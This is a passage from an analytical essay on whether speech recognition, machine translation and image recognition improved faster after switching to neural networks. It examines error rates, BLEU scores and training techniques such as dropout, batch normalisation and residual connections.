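The gains were smallest on YouTube and broadcast news, where the older systems did adjust for each speaker. On broadcast news, IBM's older system also used the company's full set of refinements. The 32 percent fall in the error rate on Switchboard therefore probably overstates how much a deep network improved on the best existing systems. At the average pace of 1995 to 2004, error rates took a little over three years to fall 32 percent and about seven months to fall 7 percent.

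Microsoft's network did not set a record in 2011 either. Its error rate was 18.5 percent on part of the 2003 test, while IBM's 2004 system had an error rate of 16.1 percent on the whole test. Microsoft's much simpler program impressed speech researchers because it came close with about a seventh of the training speech. AlexNet, by contrast, immediately beat every existing image recognition system.

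### The pace after 2011

Other laboratories soon reached error rates of 12 to 14 percent on the 2000 test with fairly simple networks. IBM reported 10.4 percent in 2014 and 8.0 percent in 2015. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported 5.8 percent for Microsoft's system and 5.9 percent for professional transcribers. IBM reported 5.5 percent in March 2017, and Microsoft reached 5.1 percent that August, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition Tech Sets New Record*.

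| Period | Word error rate | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 15% |
| 2000–2004 | 19.3% to 15.2% | 6% |
| 2004–2011 | 15.2% to 16.1% | none |
| 2011–2015 | 16.1% to 8.0% | 16% |
| 2015–2017 | 8.0% to 5.1% | 20% |

On these figures, error rates fell by an average of 17 percent a year in the neural period, slightly faster than in the late 1990s and far faster than in the 2000s. But the figures come from different tests. The 15.2 percent error rate for 2004 comes from that year's evaluation, and IBM's 2017 system made 40 percent more errors on that test than on the Switchboard calls from 2000. Progress between 2000 and 2004 was therefore probably faster than the table suggests, and the apparent rise in errors between 2004 and 2011 may only reflect the change of test.

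The 2000 test also overstates how well neural networks perform. In 2017, Saon and colleagues noted that 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the training recordings, and that their networks were very good at memorising speech patterns. They therefore also ran their system on the neglected EARS tests. Its error rate was 8.0 percent on the 2003 test and 7.7 percent on the 2004 test, compared with 16.1 and 15.2 percent for IBM's 2004 systems.

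This is the fairest comparison available, because the laboratory and the tests are the same and both generations of systems trained on about 2,000 hours of speech. The error rate halved in 13 years, a fall of 5 percent a year. Even if all of that improvement came after 2011, the error rate fell by an average of about 11 percent a year in the neural period, which is slower than in the late 1990s and equal to the average for 1995 to 2004.

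Mistakes in the reference transcripts distort the comparison in the opposite direction, as wrong labels do in ImageNet. The best published error rate on the 2000 test had reached 4.3 percent by 2022, and *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) lowered it to 2.3 percent, largely by correcting the references. If 2 points of every score come from mistakes in the references, the avoidable error fell by 22 percent a year from 2011 to 2017 and by 16 percent a year in the late 1990s. Error clearly fell faster in the neural period than in the years just before it. Whether it also fell faster than in the 1990s depends on which of these corrections is larger, and the evidence doesn't settle that.

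More training speech explains little of the improvement after 2011. In 2015, Saon and colleagues found that going from 262 to 1,975 hours lowered an ordinary deep network's error rate from 11.9 to 10.3 percent, and some of that may have come from enlarging its output layer. They expected machines to match human accuracy within a decade, most likely with several orders of magnitude more training data. IBM's 2017 system used the same 1,975 hours and still cut the error rate from 8.0 to 5.5 percent. Better acoustic networks account for roughly three quarters of that reduction and better language models for the rest. One of the acoustic networks was a residual network, the design that had won ImageNet in 2015. Training it took about 80 days, so compute had grown as well.

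Whether a 5.5 percent error rate matched human accuracy depends on which transcribers it is compared with. IBM hired three transcribers and had a fourth check their work, and the best of them had an error rate of 5.1 percent. On calls between friends and relatives, the same transcriber's rate was 6.8 percent and the IBM system's was 10.3 percent. Switchboard now leaves little room to measure further improvement, because even commercial systems have error rates below 5 percent once the reference transcripts are corrected.

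### Neural speech recognition before 2011

Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan had built speech recognisers from neural networks and hidden Markov models by around 1990. In these hybrid systems the network takes in several neighbouring slices of sound and gives the probability of each state. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, and Bayes' rule supplies it up to a constant that doesn't affect the result:

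P(sound | state) ∝ P(state | sound) ÷ P(state)

Seide and colleagues used the same arrangement. They describe their method as a classic hybrid combined with context-dependent states and a new way of starting training.

Researchers also knew in the 1990s that larger networks did better. In *Size matters* (1999), Ellis and Morgan varied the size of a network and the amount of broadcast news it trained on. Each network had a single hidden layer, with nine slices of sound as input and 54 speech sounds as possible outputs. Error fell when they enlarged the network and the training set together. Similar reasoning later led laboratories to train very large models.

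Their networks were tiny by later standards. Ellis (1998) presented one with 2,000 hidden units, trained on 37 hours of speech. With nine slices of 13 numbers each as input, it would have had about 340,000 weights. Microsoft's 2011 network had roughly 130 times as many weights, with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units and an output for each of 9,304 states.

In Microsoft's own tests, the largest single improvement came from adding layers. On the 2000 test, a network with one hidden layer that took in a single slice of audio had an error rate of 26.0 percent, worse than the Gaussian mixtures' 23.6 percent. Adding five slices on each side lowered the network's rate to 22.4 percent, and spreading the same total number of weights over seven layers lowered it to 17.1 percent. Matching the recordings to the states more accurately and then removing two thirds of the weights brought it to 16.1 percent.

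At the time, pretraining was the obvious candidate for a new idea. In pretraining, each layer first learns to model patterns in the sound without labels. Its early successes revived interest in deep networks for speech, but it improved results on Switchboard by less than one percentage point. Hinton and colleagues concluded that choosing the initial random weights carefully shortened training about as much as pretraining did. They credited most of the deep networks' gain to neighbouring slices and context-dependent states. However, Ellis and Morgan had already used neighbouring slices, and the context-dependent states came from the Gaussian-mixture systems.

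That leaves depth and size as the main changes. Hinton and colleagues write that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of the early 1990s could train networks with many layers on large amounts of data. By 2012 graphics processors had made training ten to a hundred times faster. The Switchboard calls that Microsoft used dated from the 1990s, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the delay in speech recognition well. Three researchers produced the Switchboard result seven years after DARPA's programme had ended, so a surge of effort doesn't explain the timing well either.

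## Did machine translation improve faster once neural networks took over?

Machine translation switched to neural networks between 2014 and 2016, several years after speech and vision. In English-to-French translation, human ratings rose roughly three times as fast over those two years as they had from 2007 to 2012. It is much less clear whether the faster pace lasted, because most later results use an automatic score that is a poor guide to progress across years.

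### How the two methods work

Phrase-based translation, the leading method until 2015, learns from parallel text, which is a large collection of sentences paired with human translations. A program matches up the words in each pair and builds a table of short phrases, with a probability for each possible translation. To translate a new sentence, it tries many ways of dividing it into phrases, translating them and putting them in order, and keeps the candidate with the highest score:

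score = w₁ × log(phrase probabilities) + w₂ × log(language model probability) + other terms

The language model is trained only on text in the target language, and gives higher scores to candidate translations that read well. Neural networks first entered statistical translation systems as extra terms in the formula for scoring candidates. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes a network that scores pairs of phrases.

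Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, did without the phrase table. One network turned an English sentence into a list of 8,000 numbers, and a second used the list to write the French sentence one word at a time. Training raised the probability of the correct translation, which is a product:

P(translation | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | source, word 1) × …

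Compressing a long sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers loses information. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept a separate list for every English word. Before writing each French word, their network calculated a weight for every English word and took the weighted average of the lists. This method, called attention, let the network translate "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne" by giving the most weight first to "Area", then to "Economic", then to "European".

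### What BLEU can and cannot measure

BLEU, the standard automatic score, measures the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in a program's translation that also appear in a human one. It combines the four shares and lowers the score if the output is too short. A perfect match scores 100. If the human wrote "the talks broke down on Friday" and the program wrote "negotiations collapsed on Friday", only two of the program's four words and one of its three word pairs would match, although the meaning is the same.

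This does limited harm when researchers compare similar systems on the same sentences. Comparing scores from different years is much riskier, since the test changes. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, ran one system on the test sentences from two annual contests. Averaged over seven language pairs, it scored 41.5 on the 2007 test and 30.0 on the 2012 test. Scores also depend on the scoring script. The best English-to-French entry of 2014 scores 35.8 with one script and 37.0 with another.

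### The pace before neural networks

Graham and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the translations. They took the best entries from the 2007 and 2012 editions of WMT, the field's main contest. These covered translation between English and each of German, French and Spanish, and from Czech into English. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated single sentences on a 100-point scale, once for fluency and once for adequacy, meaning how well the sentence conveyed the meaning of a human translation. Each batch of 100 included ten sentences that the researchers had deliberately damaged. They discarded the ratings of anyone who did not reliably score these lower, which left about 140,000 of the original 220,000 ratings.

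The best systems' ratings rose by only 4.5 points for fluency and 2.0 for adequacy, but the 2012 test was harder. A single current system scored 5.9 points lower for fluency and 8.3 points lower for adequacy on the 2012 test than on the earlier one. Adding these differences to the rating increases gives Graham and colleagues' estimate that both measures improved by just over 10 points in five years, or about 2 points a year.

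Most of the estimated gain in adequacy thus comes from the correction for difficulty, which may be too large. The 2007 test had been public for years, and the system used to compare the tests may have been trained on it. In Czech-to-English, that system's BLEU score was 52.3 on the 2007 test and 25.0 on the 2012 test, a suspiciously wide gap. Without Czech, the average gain falls to about 8.5 points. Gains also varied widely by language, from 22 points for fluency in Czech-to-English to none in English-to-German. Still, phrase-based translation was improving in most languages, with no sign of a plateau like the one in speech recognition.

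### From 2014 to 2016

Neural systems at first translated less well than existing systems. The table gives BLEU scores for English-to-French on the 2014 WMT test, where the standard phrase-based system scored 33.3 and the best contest entry scored 37.0. Averaging the predictions of several networks usually improves results, so the table lists single networks and combinations separately.

| Neural system | One network | Several combined |
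|---|---|---|
| Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 | 28.5 | |
| Sutskever and colleagues, 2014 | 30.6 | 34.8 |
| Luong and colleagues, 2015 | 33.1 | 37.5 |
| Google, 2016 | 39.0 | 40.4 |

Sutskever and colleagues gained over 4 BLEU points simply by feeding in the English words in reverse order, which put the start of each sentence closer to the start of its translation. Attention produced a larger gain, raising Bahdanau and colleagues' score from 17.8 to 26.8 with the same training text and similar training time. Much of their remaining gap with the phrase-based system came from their network's vocabulary, which was limited to the 30,000 most common words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored 36.2 and the phrase-based system scored 35.6.

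Researchers solved the vocabulary problem by splitting rare words into fragments. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, used this technique and created extra training text by machine-translating news articles. Among systems limited to the contest's own data, theirs won or tied for first in seven of the eight translation directions they entered. A year earlier, a neural system from Montreal had come first in English-to-German and third in three other directions. The contest's judges only ranked translations against each other, so these results show when neural systems took the lead but not how much translation improved.

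A 2015 contest in translating TED talks gives a better measure. Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues (2016), in *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality*, studied the English-to-German entries after professional translators had corrected 600 sentences with as few changes as possible. The neural system, from Stanford, needed 16.2 edits per 100 words, 26 percent fewer than the 21.8 needed by the best phrase-based system, though edit counts don't measure how much time the translators saved. The neural system made half as many word-order errors and misplaced 70 percent fewer verbs, which German often puts at the end of a clause. Extra data cannot explain the result, because the systems had similar amounts of parallel text and the three phrase-based ones also used between 0.9 and 3.1 billion words of additional text, mostly for their language models.

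Google then replaced its phrase-based system with a neural one. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) report in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that the new system cut translation errors by 60 percent. This figure comes from quality ratings rather than a count of errors. Raters fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6, and the reduction is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new one closed. From Chinese to English, for example, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the new system closed 60 percent of the gap. The share ranged from 58 to 87 percent across six translation directions. The gap to a perfect score of 6 shrank by 25 to 49 percent. The sentences were fairly simple, and raters saw each one in isolation.

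### Was progress faster?

English-to-French translation offers the closest comparison of the two periods. In Google's test on the 2014 contest sentences, the best phrase-based entry scored 3.87 and the neural system 4.46, a gain of 10 percent of the scale in two years. Graham and colleagues estimated gains of 7 to 9 percent of their scale for the same language pair over five years. Progress was therefore about three times as fast during the switch to neural networks, though this ratio is rough because the two groups used different scales and kinds of raters.

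BLEU scores don't clearly show whether machine translation improved faster once neural networks took over. The best English-to-French score rose from 37.0 in 2014 to 41.2 in 2016, or 2.1 points a year. From 2007 to 2012 it had risen by 0.9 points a year, or 2.2 after correcting for harder tests. BLEU also didn't capture everything human raters noticed, and it could rise because of changes they didn't notice. When Google trained its system to maximise BLEU, the score rose from 40.4 to 41.2 but the human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44.

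The same uncertainty affects the years after the switch. *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich and Zhang, 2019) lists results on one German-to-English test for which every system was trained on the same 159,000 sentence pairs. The best neural score rose from 25.5 in 2016 to 33.8 in 2018 and 35.3 in 2019. Part of that gain was catching up with a phrase-based system, which scored 28.2. Measured from 28.2, the gain was 2.4 points a year. From 2007 to 2012, the best German-to-English score had risen by 0.5 points a year without a correction for harder tests, or 2.9 with one. So there was a clear jump, but the case for a lasting acceleration is much weaker than in image recognition.

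Starting in 2017, transformers replaced the networks of this period, and general-purpose language models with the same design now do much of the translating.

### How much text a neural system needs

At first, neural translation beat phrase-based translation only when it had enough training text. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system to translate English into Spanish, using between 0.4 million and 386 million words of parallel text. With the smallest amount, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU to the phrase-based system's 16.4, and its output was fluent Spanish unrelated to the source. The two score curves cross at about 15 million words, and 24 million was the smallest amount tested at which the neural system scored higher, by 25.7 to 24.7. With all the text, it scored 31.1, ahead of even a phrase-based system with a 2-billion-word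 language model (30.4).

The neural system was also more fragile. When trained on medical text and tested on law, it scored 3.9, while the phrase-based system scored 10.2. Its mistakes could be harder to spot. The phrase-based system left a rare German verb for surrounding someone untranslated, while the neural one wrote "police stabbed him".

Koehn and Knowles used the same settings for every amount of text, and Sennrich and Zhang suspected that these suited only large collections. If so, the crossing point was weaker evidence that neural networks need a lot of data. Sennrich and Zhang repeated the comparison from German to English, changing the neural system step by step. The table shows BLEU scores with two amounts of parallel text.

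| System | 100,000 words | 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural, with settings like Koehn and Knowles's | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| + newer network design and training methods | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| + fewer, shorter word fragments | 12.1 | |
| + smaller training batches | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| + heavier dropout | 15.9 | 33.6 |
| + other settings adjusted | 16.6 | 32.8 |

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its examples. Here it also removed whole words at random. The original neural system still trailed when trained on 3.2 million words, while the adjusted one was ahead with 100,000. Better technique cut the amount of text needed to pull ahead by a factor of more than 30, on the same language pair and test.

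The table also shows why it is hard to divide the credit between data and technique. Increasing the data from 100,000 to 3.2 million words added 25.7 points to the original neural system's score but only 16.2 to the adjusted system's. The technical changes together added 16.6 points with the smaller collection and 7.1 with the larger one. Data and technique each added more without the other, so any split depends on which is assumed to have come first.

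The amount of text a neural network needs to beat a phrase-based system seems to have fallen since the first neural translation systems. In 2014, Bahdanau and colleagues' network lost to a phrase-based system despite training on 348 million words. Three years later, Koehn and Knowles's network won with 24 million. The languages and rival systems differ, but the drop is large enough that better techniques probably account for much of it. Estimates of A based only on training compute would leave out part of this gain, because a method that needs less text is valuable even if it uses as much compute.

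### Three fields, three dates

The table compares the switch to neural networks in the three fields. To make the gains comparable, it also converts them into years of progress at the earlier pace, using 1995–2004 as the baseline for speech and the PASCAL contest for images.

| Field | Date of switch | Pace before | Gain at the switch | Gain in years | Pace after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 2011 | 15% fewer errors a year in the late 1990s, none in 2004–11 | 7–32% fewer errors | 0.6–3 | 11–17% fewer errors a year to 2017 |
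| Image recognition | 2012 | 9% fewer errors in 2010–11; about 5 points a year on PASCAL | 36% fewer errors; 12 points on PASCAL | 2–3 | 40% fewer errors a year to 2015, then 21% |
| Translation | 2014–16 | About 2 rating points in 100 a year | 5–10 rating points; 26% fewer edits | 2.5–6 | Unclear from BLEU |

None of the gains equaled the progress made over decades of earlier work. The transition was important in speech and vision because progress continued quickly afterwards.

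The order of the dates fits the computing explanation fairly well. Sutskever and colleagues needed eight graphics processors for about ten days, roughly seven times AlexNet's processor time. They found a single processor too slow, since at the speeds they report it would have taken more than five weeks per network. Google used 96 processors for six days on the same language pair, which increased processor time about sevenfold again, before allowing for faster chips. Bentivogli and colleagues say that neural translation had earlier required too much computing to compete.

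Neural methods spread to translation too slowly for the boom to have come from a single discovery that worked everywhere. Translation needed its own ideas, and one of them, attention, made a large difference without more text or much more training time. But the basic plan was old. Bahdanau and colleagues cite a 1997 attempt to translate with one network that encodes a sentence and another that decodes it. If new ideas drove the boom, each field seems to have had its own, which researchers began to use at different times.

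Phrase-based systems had learned from large collections of translated text for years, and the neural networks that overtook them used much the same text. A shortage of text is therefore a poor explanation for when neural networks took over, at least for the major European languages. Data could still have delayed the switch indirectly, since earlier, weaker neural techniques would have needed more of it.

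More research effort could explain the timing in translation, though not in speech, where the switch came before AlexNet. By 2014 AlexNet's success had drawn people and money into neural networks, and Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, was working on translation at Google. Google's 2016 paper has 31 authors, while the two main papers of 2014 have three each. The contest records show a smaller change. In 2015, 24 institutions entered 68 systems in ten translation directions (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015, *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*). In 2016, 24 institutions again took part, entering 102 systems in twelve directions (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*).

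## Did the transition open a new pool of easy ideas?

Between 2010 and 2015, researchers found six widely used techniques for training neural networks, most of which take only a few lines of code. In direct comparisons, three of them each cut the error rate in image recognition by 12 or 13 percent. The design they improved was already more than twenty years old. The transition therefore opened a pool of easy ideas, though computing power was probably much of the reason, because some of the techniques are useless in small networks. Improvements this large seem to have become rarer in image recognition after about 2016.

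### A design from the 1980s

AlexNet's two main ingredients were old. *Lecture 18* (Finn and Anari, 2020) dates backpropagation in multilayer networks to 1974 and the first convolutional network, Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, to 1980. LeCun combined the two in 1989.

LeCun's 1989 network read handwritten zip code digits. It learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels and had 9,760 weights; AlexNet had about 6,000 times as many. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022, in *Deep Neural Nets* on the ICLR Blog Track, and found that it differed from a modern network in little except size. Both are stacks of layers trained end to end by backpropagation.

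But networks with many layers were hard to train. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that many researchers wrongly concluded that a deep network could not learn from random starting weights. Most of the techniques found between 2010 and 2015 made such training easier.

### Six techniques and their measured gains

After a neuron has computed its weighted sum, it applies a fixed curve called an activation function. A common choice was tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Backpropagation multiplies the learning signal by the slope of this curve at every layer, so the signal almost disappears where the curve is flat. At an input of 3, for example, the slope of tanh is about 0.01. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which Vinod Nair and Hinton proposed in 2010, uses a different function:

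f(x) = max(0, x)

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) has a slope of 1 for every positive input. Krizhevsky and colleagues tested ReLUs on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25 percent six times faster than the same network with tanh. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each network, which makes the comparison fair. They note that the speedup varies with the network's design.

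ReLU also improved accuracy. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, trained a slightly smaller AlexNet on reduced-size ImageNet photographs, changing one design choice at a time. Top-1 accuracy was 47.1 percent with ReLU, 40.1 percent with tanh and 38.9 percent with no activation function, so tanh added only 1.2 percentage points.

A second problem arises before training begins. If the random starting weights are too small, the signal shrinks at every layer, and if they are too large, it explodes. A neuron with n inputs adds up n terms, so the variance of its sum is about n times the variance of the weights times the average squared input. ReLU sets about half of the values to zero, which halves that average. To keep the signal the same size from one layer to the next, we need

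n × (variance of the weights) × ½ = 1, so variance of the weights = 2/n

AlexNet instead drew its weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer. For neurons with 4,096 inputs, that shrinks the signal by more than half per layer. This is tolerable over a few layers, but after 20 the signal would be nearly eight million times smaller. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived an initialisation suited to ReLUs and used it to train very deep networks from scratch. Their top-5 error on ImageNet was 4.94 percent, against 6.66 percent for the 2014 winner. A new activation function and new network designs also contributed to that gain. LeCun's 1989 network already scaled its starting weights to the number of inputs, so the idea was not wholly new.

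Dropout, which also helped neural translation systems learn from little text, keeps a network from memorising its training examples. For each example, the program switches off each hidden neuron with probability one half. At test time it uses all the neurons and halves their outgoing weights, which approximates averaging the predictions of a huge number of networks. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues tried it on several kinds of data in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012).

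| Task | Error without dropout | Error with dropout | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs (2010 test, top-1) | 48.6% | 42.4% | 13% |
| TIMIT speech | 22.7% | 19.7% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.6% | 15.6% | 6% |
| Reuters documents, by topic | 31.05% | 29.62% | 5% |

The best hand-designed system had an error rate of 45.7 percent on the same ImageNet test. This network, a forerunner of AlexNet, beat that rate only when it used dropout. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the version without dropout, because the researchers chose the network design that worked best with dropout. Still, it is good evidence that dropout, then a recent idea, helped determine when computer vision switched to deep learning. Dropout cannot have influenced the timing in speech recognition, which switched in 2011, before Hinton and colleagues had published the method.

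Adam, by Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, changes how training adjusts the weights. Ordinary gradient descent uses one learning rate for every weight, which may be too large for some and too small for others. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g (the direction and steepness of the error) and one of its square:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g
v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²
w ← w − (learning rate) × m/√v

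Dividing by √v evens out the step sizes. The full version also corrects the averages in the first steps and adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

Adam's main benefit is saving researchers time. Its default settings work well on many kinds of problem, according to *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026). Its benefit to the final network's performance is less clear. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still recommends gradient descent with momentum, a much older method, as the baseline for anyone who wants the best test performance.

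Batch normalisation keeps the signal in a sensible range throughout training. The program processes training examples in small batches. For each neuron, it subtracts the batch's average and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns:

x̂ = (x − batch mean) / √(batch variance)
y = scale × x̂ + shift

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) tested its method on a variant of GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 ImageNet contest. It counted the training steps the variant needed with batch normalization to match its best top-1 accuracy without it, 72.2 percent.

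| Network | Steps to reach 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| + batch normalisation only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| + other changes, learning rate 5 times higher | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| + other changes, learning rate 30 times higher | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

Batch normalisation alone cut the number of training steps by a factor of 2.3. The often-quoted 14-fold saving also required other changes, including a higher learning rate, removing dropout and shuffling the training examples more thoroughly. But the higher learning rate should count partly as a benefit of batch normalisation, because the original network's weights grew without limit when Ioffe and Szegedy raised its learning rate fivefold.

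Residual connections solved a stranger problem. Adding layers to an already deep network made it worse, even on its own training examples. This should not happen in principle, since the extra layers could simply copy their input and leave the result unchanged. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, made copying the default by adding the input of each small group of layers to its output:

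y = F(x) + x

The layers now only have to learn the correction F(x), and if no correction helps, they can learn to output zero. The addition needs no extra weights and almost no extra computation, so networks with and without it can be compared fairly. The table gives top-1 error rates on ImageNet.

| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

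Residual connections made almost no difference in networks with 18 layers, but cut the error rate by 12 percent in networks with 34. Kaiming He and his colleagues could not fully explain the problem they had solved. They doubted that vanishing learning signals were the cause, because their networks without residual connections already used batch normalisation, and they left the question for later work.

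### What made these finds cheap

Fourteen people wrote the six main papers, including Nair and Hinton's on ReLU. Google's 2016 paper on translation had more than twice as many authors. Four Microsoft researchers produced both the new initialisation and residual connections within a year.

Testing the ideas also took little computation. Mishkin and colleagues trained each version of their basic network in about a day on a single graphics processor. Some of the changes they tested were almost trivial. Lowering the learning rate in a straight line, instead of cutting it tenfold at intervals, raised accuracy from 47.1 to 49.3 percent. But finding an idea can take more computation than checking it later. Ioffe and Szegedy trained their networks on a large distributed system of a kind few groups outside companies like Google had.

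The techniques also spread easily between fields, unlike hand-designed features. A formula for measuring edges in a photograph is no use in speech recognition, but dropout worked on photographs, speech and text in its first paper. He and colleagues developed residual connections for photographs in 2015, and IBM was using them in its speech recognition system by early 2017. Adam has spread to finance, where *Applying Deep Learning to Calibrate Stochastic Volatility Models* (2023) describes it as a common default. One good idea could therefore speed up several fields at once, raising measured research productivity in each.

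### Would the new techniques have worked in 1989?

Karpathy's reconstruction is a direct test. The original data appear to be lost, so he made a substitute of the same size from a later collection of handwritten digits. The rebuilt network made 82 errors on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in the 1989 paper. He then added modern techniques one after another.

| Version | Test errors | Error rate |
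|---|---|---|
| 1989 design, rebuilt | 82 | 4.09% |
| + modern way of measuring error during training | 87 | 4.38% |
| + Adam, with a penalty on large weights | 72 | 3.59% |
| + training pictures shifted by up to a pixel | 43 | 2.19% |
| + dropout and ReLU | 32 | 1.59% |

The number of errors fell by about 60 percent, though the training pictures were the same and the finished network ran just as fast. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of this reduction came from shifting the pictures, which is not one of the six techniques. Adam, dropout and ReLU by themselves would cut errors by about 38 percent. The test set is small, so the size of each step is uncertain, and Karpathy could see the test results while choosing what to try next.

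For comparison, training the 1989 design on 50,000 pictures, about seven times as many, cut the errors from 82 to 54. At this small scale, better technique reduced errors more than the extra data did. Combining the two left 24 errors.

Hardware was not an absolute barrier to using these ideas in 1989. LeCun's original network took three days to train on a workstation, and the improved version would have taken about twelve days.

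Slow training was a major barrier to finding new ideas. At three days per run, one workstation could complete about 120 experiments in a year. Karpathy's laptop trained the 1989 network in 90 seconds, so it could complete 120 runs in three hours. Researchers who can run experiments that quickly are freer to try ideas that will probably fail.

Some ideas also showed little benefit in small networks. When Karpathy replaced tanh with ReLU in the 1989 network and changed nothing else, the results did not improve much. A researcher who tried this in 1989 would have had little reason to continue. Karpathy adds that batch normalisation and residual connections matter only in much larger networks. Similarly, Kaiming He and colleagues found that residual connections barely improved accuracy at 18 layers. Researchers had to be able to train both 18-layer and 34-layer networks to notice that, without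 residual connections, the deeper one does worse.

This supports LeCun's view in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that the available hardware and software have greatly influenced deep learning research. But ideas also affected what researchers could do with the hardware. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks if they had used tanh. If computing speed doubles every two years, a sixfold speed-up is equivalent to about five years of hardware progress. Hardware made these ideas worth finding, and the ideas then let researchers do more with the same hardware, so treating the pool of ideas as an alternative to the computing explanation is misleading.

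### Overlapping gains and forgotten failures

Listing the six gains separately overstates the size of the pool, because some of the techniques solve the same problem. The table shows the top-1 accuracy Mishkin and colleagues measured for several activation functions with and without batch normalisation.

| Activation function | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
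| Sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) | Did not train | 47.5% |
| tanh | 40.1% | 44.8% |
| ReLU (2010) | 47.1% | 49.9% |
| ELU (2015) | 48.8% | 49.8% |

Over a tanh baseline, ReLU adds 7.0 points and batch normalisation adds 4.7. Together they add 9.8, about a sixth less than the 11.7 points their separate gains sum to. Mishkin and colleagues also found a modest overlap when they combined several other improvements.

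The overlap is larger in other cases. With batch normalisation, a network that uses the old sigmoid curve performs slightly better than a ReLU network without it, so either technique would have solved much of the problem of flat curves. Ioffe and Szegedy also found that batch normalisation let them remove or weaken dropout. If researchers had discovered these techniques in a different order, we would credit each technique with a different gain.

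In the last row of the table, a small pool of easy ideas seems to be running out. Replacing tanh with ReLU gained 7 points. Five years later, ELU gained less than 2 more, and even that advantage disappeared with batch normalisation. Mishkin and colleagues' package of easy improvements also helped less on better networks. It added 5.9 points to their AlexNet-style network and 3.1 points to Oxford's 16-layer one, but GoogLeNet, which its designers had already refined heavily, lost 1.3 points.

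Hindsight is harder to correct for, because the six techniques are famous for having lasted, and many others from the same years fell out of use. Stochastic pooling, a 2013 method for summarising neighbouring neurons with some randomness, scored 43.8 percent in Mishkin and colleagues' tests, against 47.1 percent for the standard method. Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked local response normalisation among the most important features of AlexNet, where it cut the top-1 error rate by 1.4 points. Less than three years later, Ioffe and Szegedy dropped it as unnecessary. Krizhevsky and colleagues also expected pretraining without labels to improve AlexNet, but later winners of the contest did not depend on it.

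We cannot say how productive the average researcher was, because nobody has counted the work that went into ideas that failed or soon became obsolete. The ideas that succeeded do show that small groups could make large gains, which is harder to explain if the boom came only from more people and money.

### Did large finds become rarer after 2016?

The best test for image recognition is *ResNet strikes back*, by Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021). They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network from 2015, kept its design and trained it with the best methods they could find six years later. Its top-1 accuracy rose from 75.3 to 80.4 percent, cutting the error rate by 21 percent.

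Part of this gain came from longer training. The original recipe went through the training photographs 90 times and the new one 600 times. A shorter version of the new recipe made 100 passes with smaller pictures, which should need a little over half as much computing as the original, and still reached 78.1 percent accuracy. Six years of better training methods therefore cut error by 11 percent without extra compute, about as much as the single step of adding residual connections had.

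Wightman and colleagues also used the long recipe to train newer designs. The table compares networks that need similar amounts of computation to process one photograph.

| Design | Accuracy with earlier recipe | Accuracy with ResNet-50's new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 80.5% |
| RegNetY-4GF | 79.4% | 81.5% |
| ViT-S | 79.8% | 80.6% |
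| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.9% | 81.6% |

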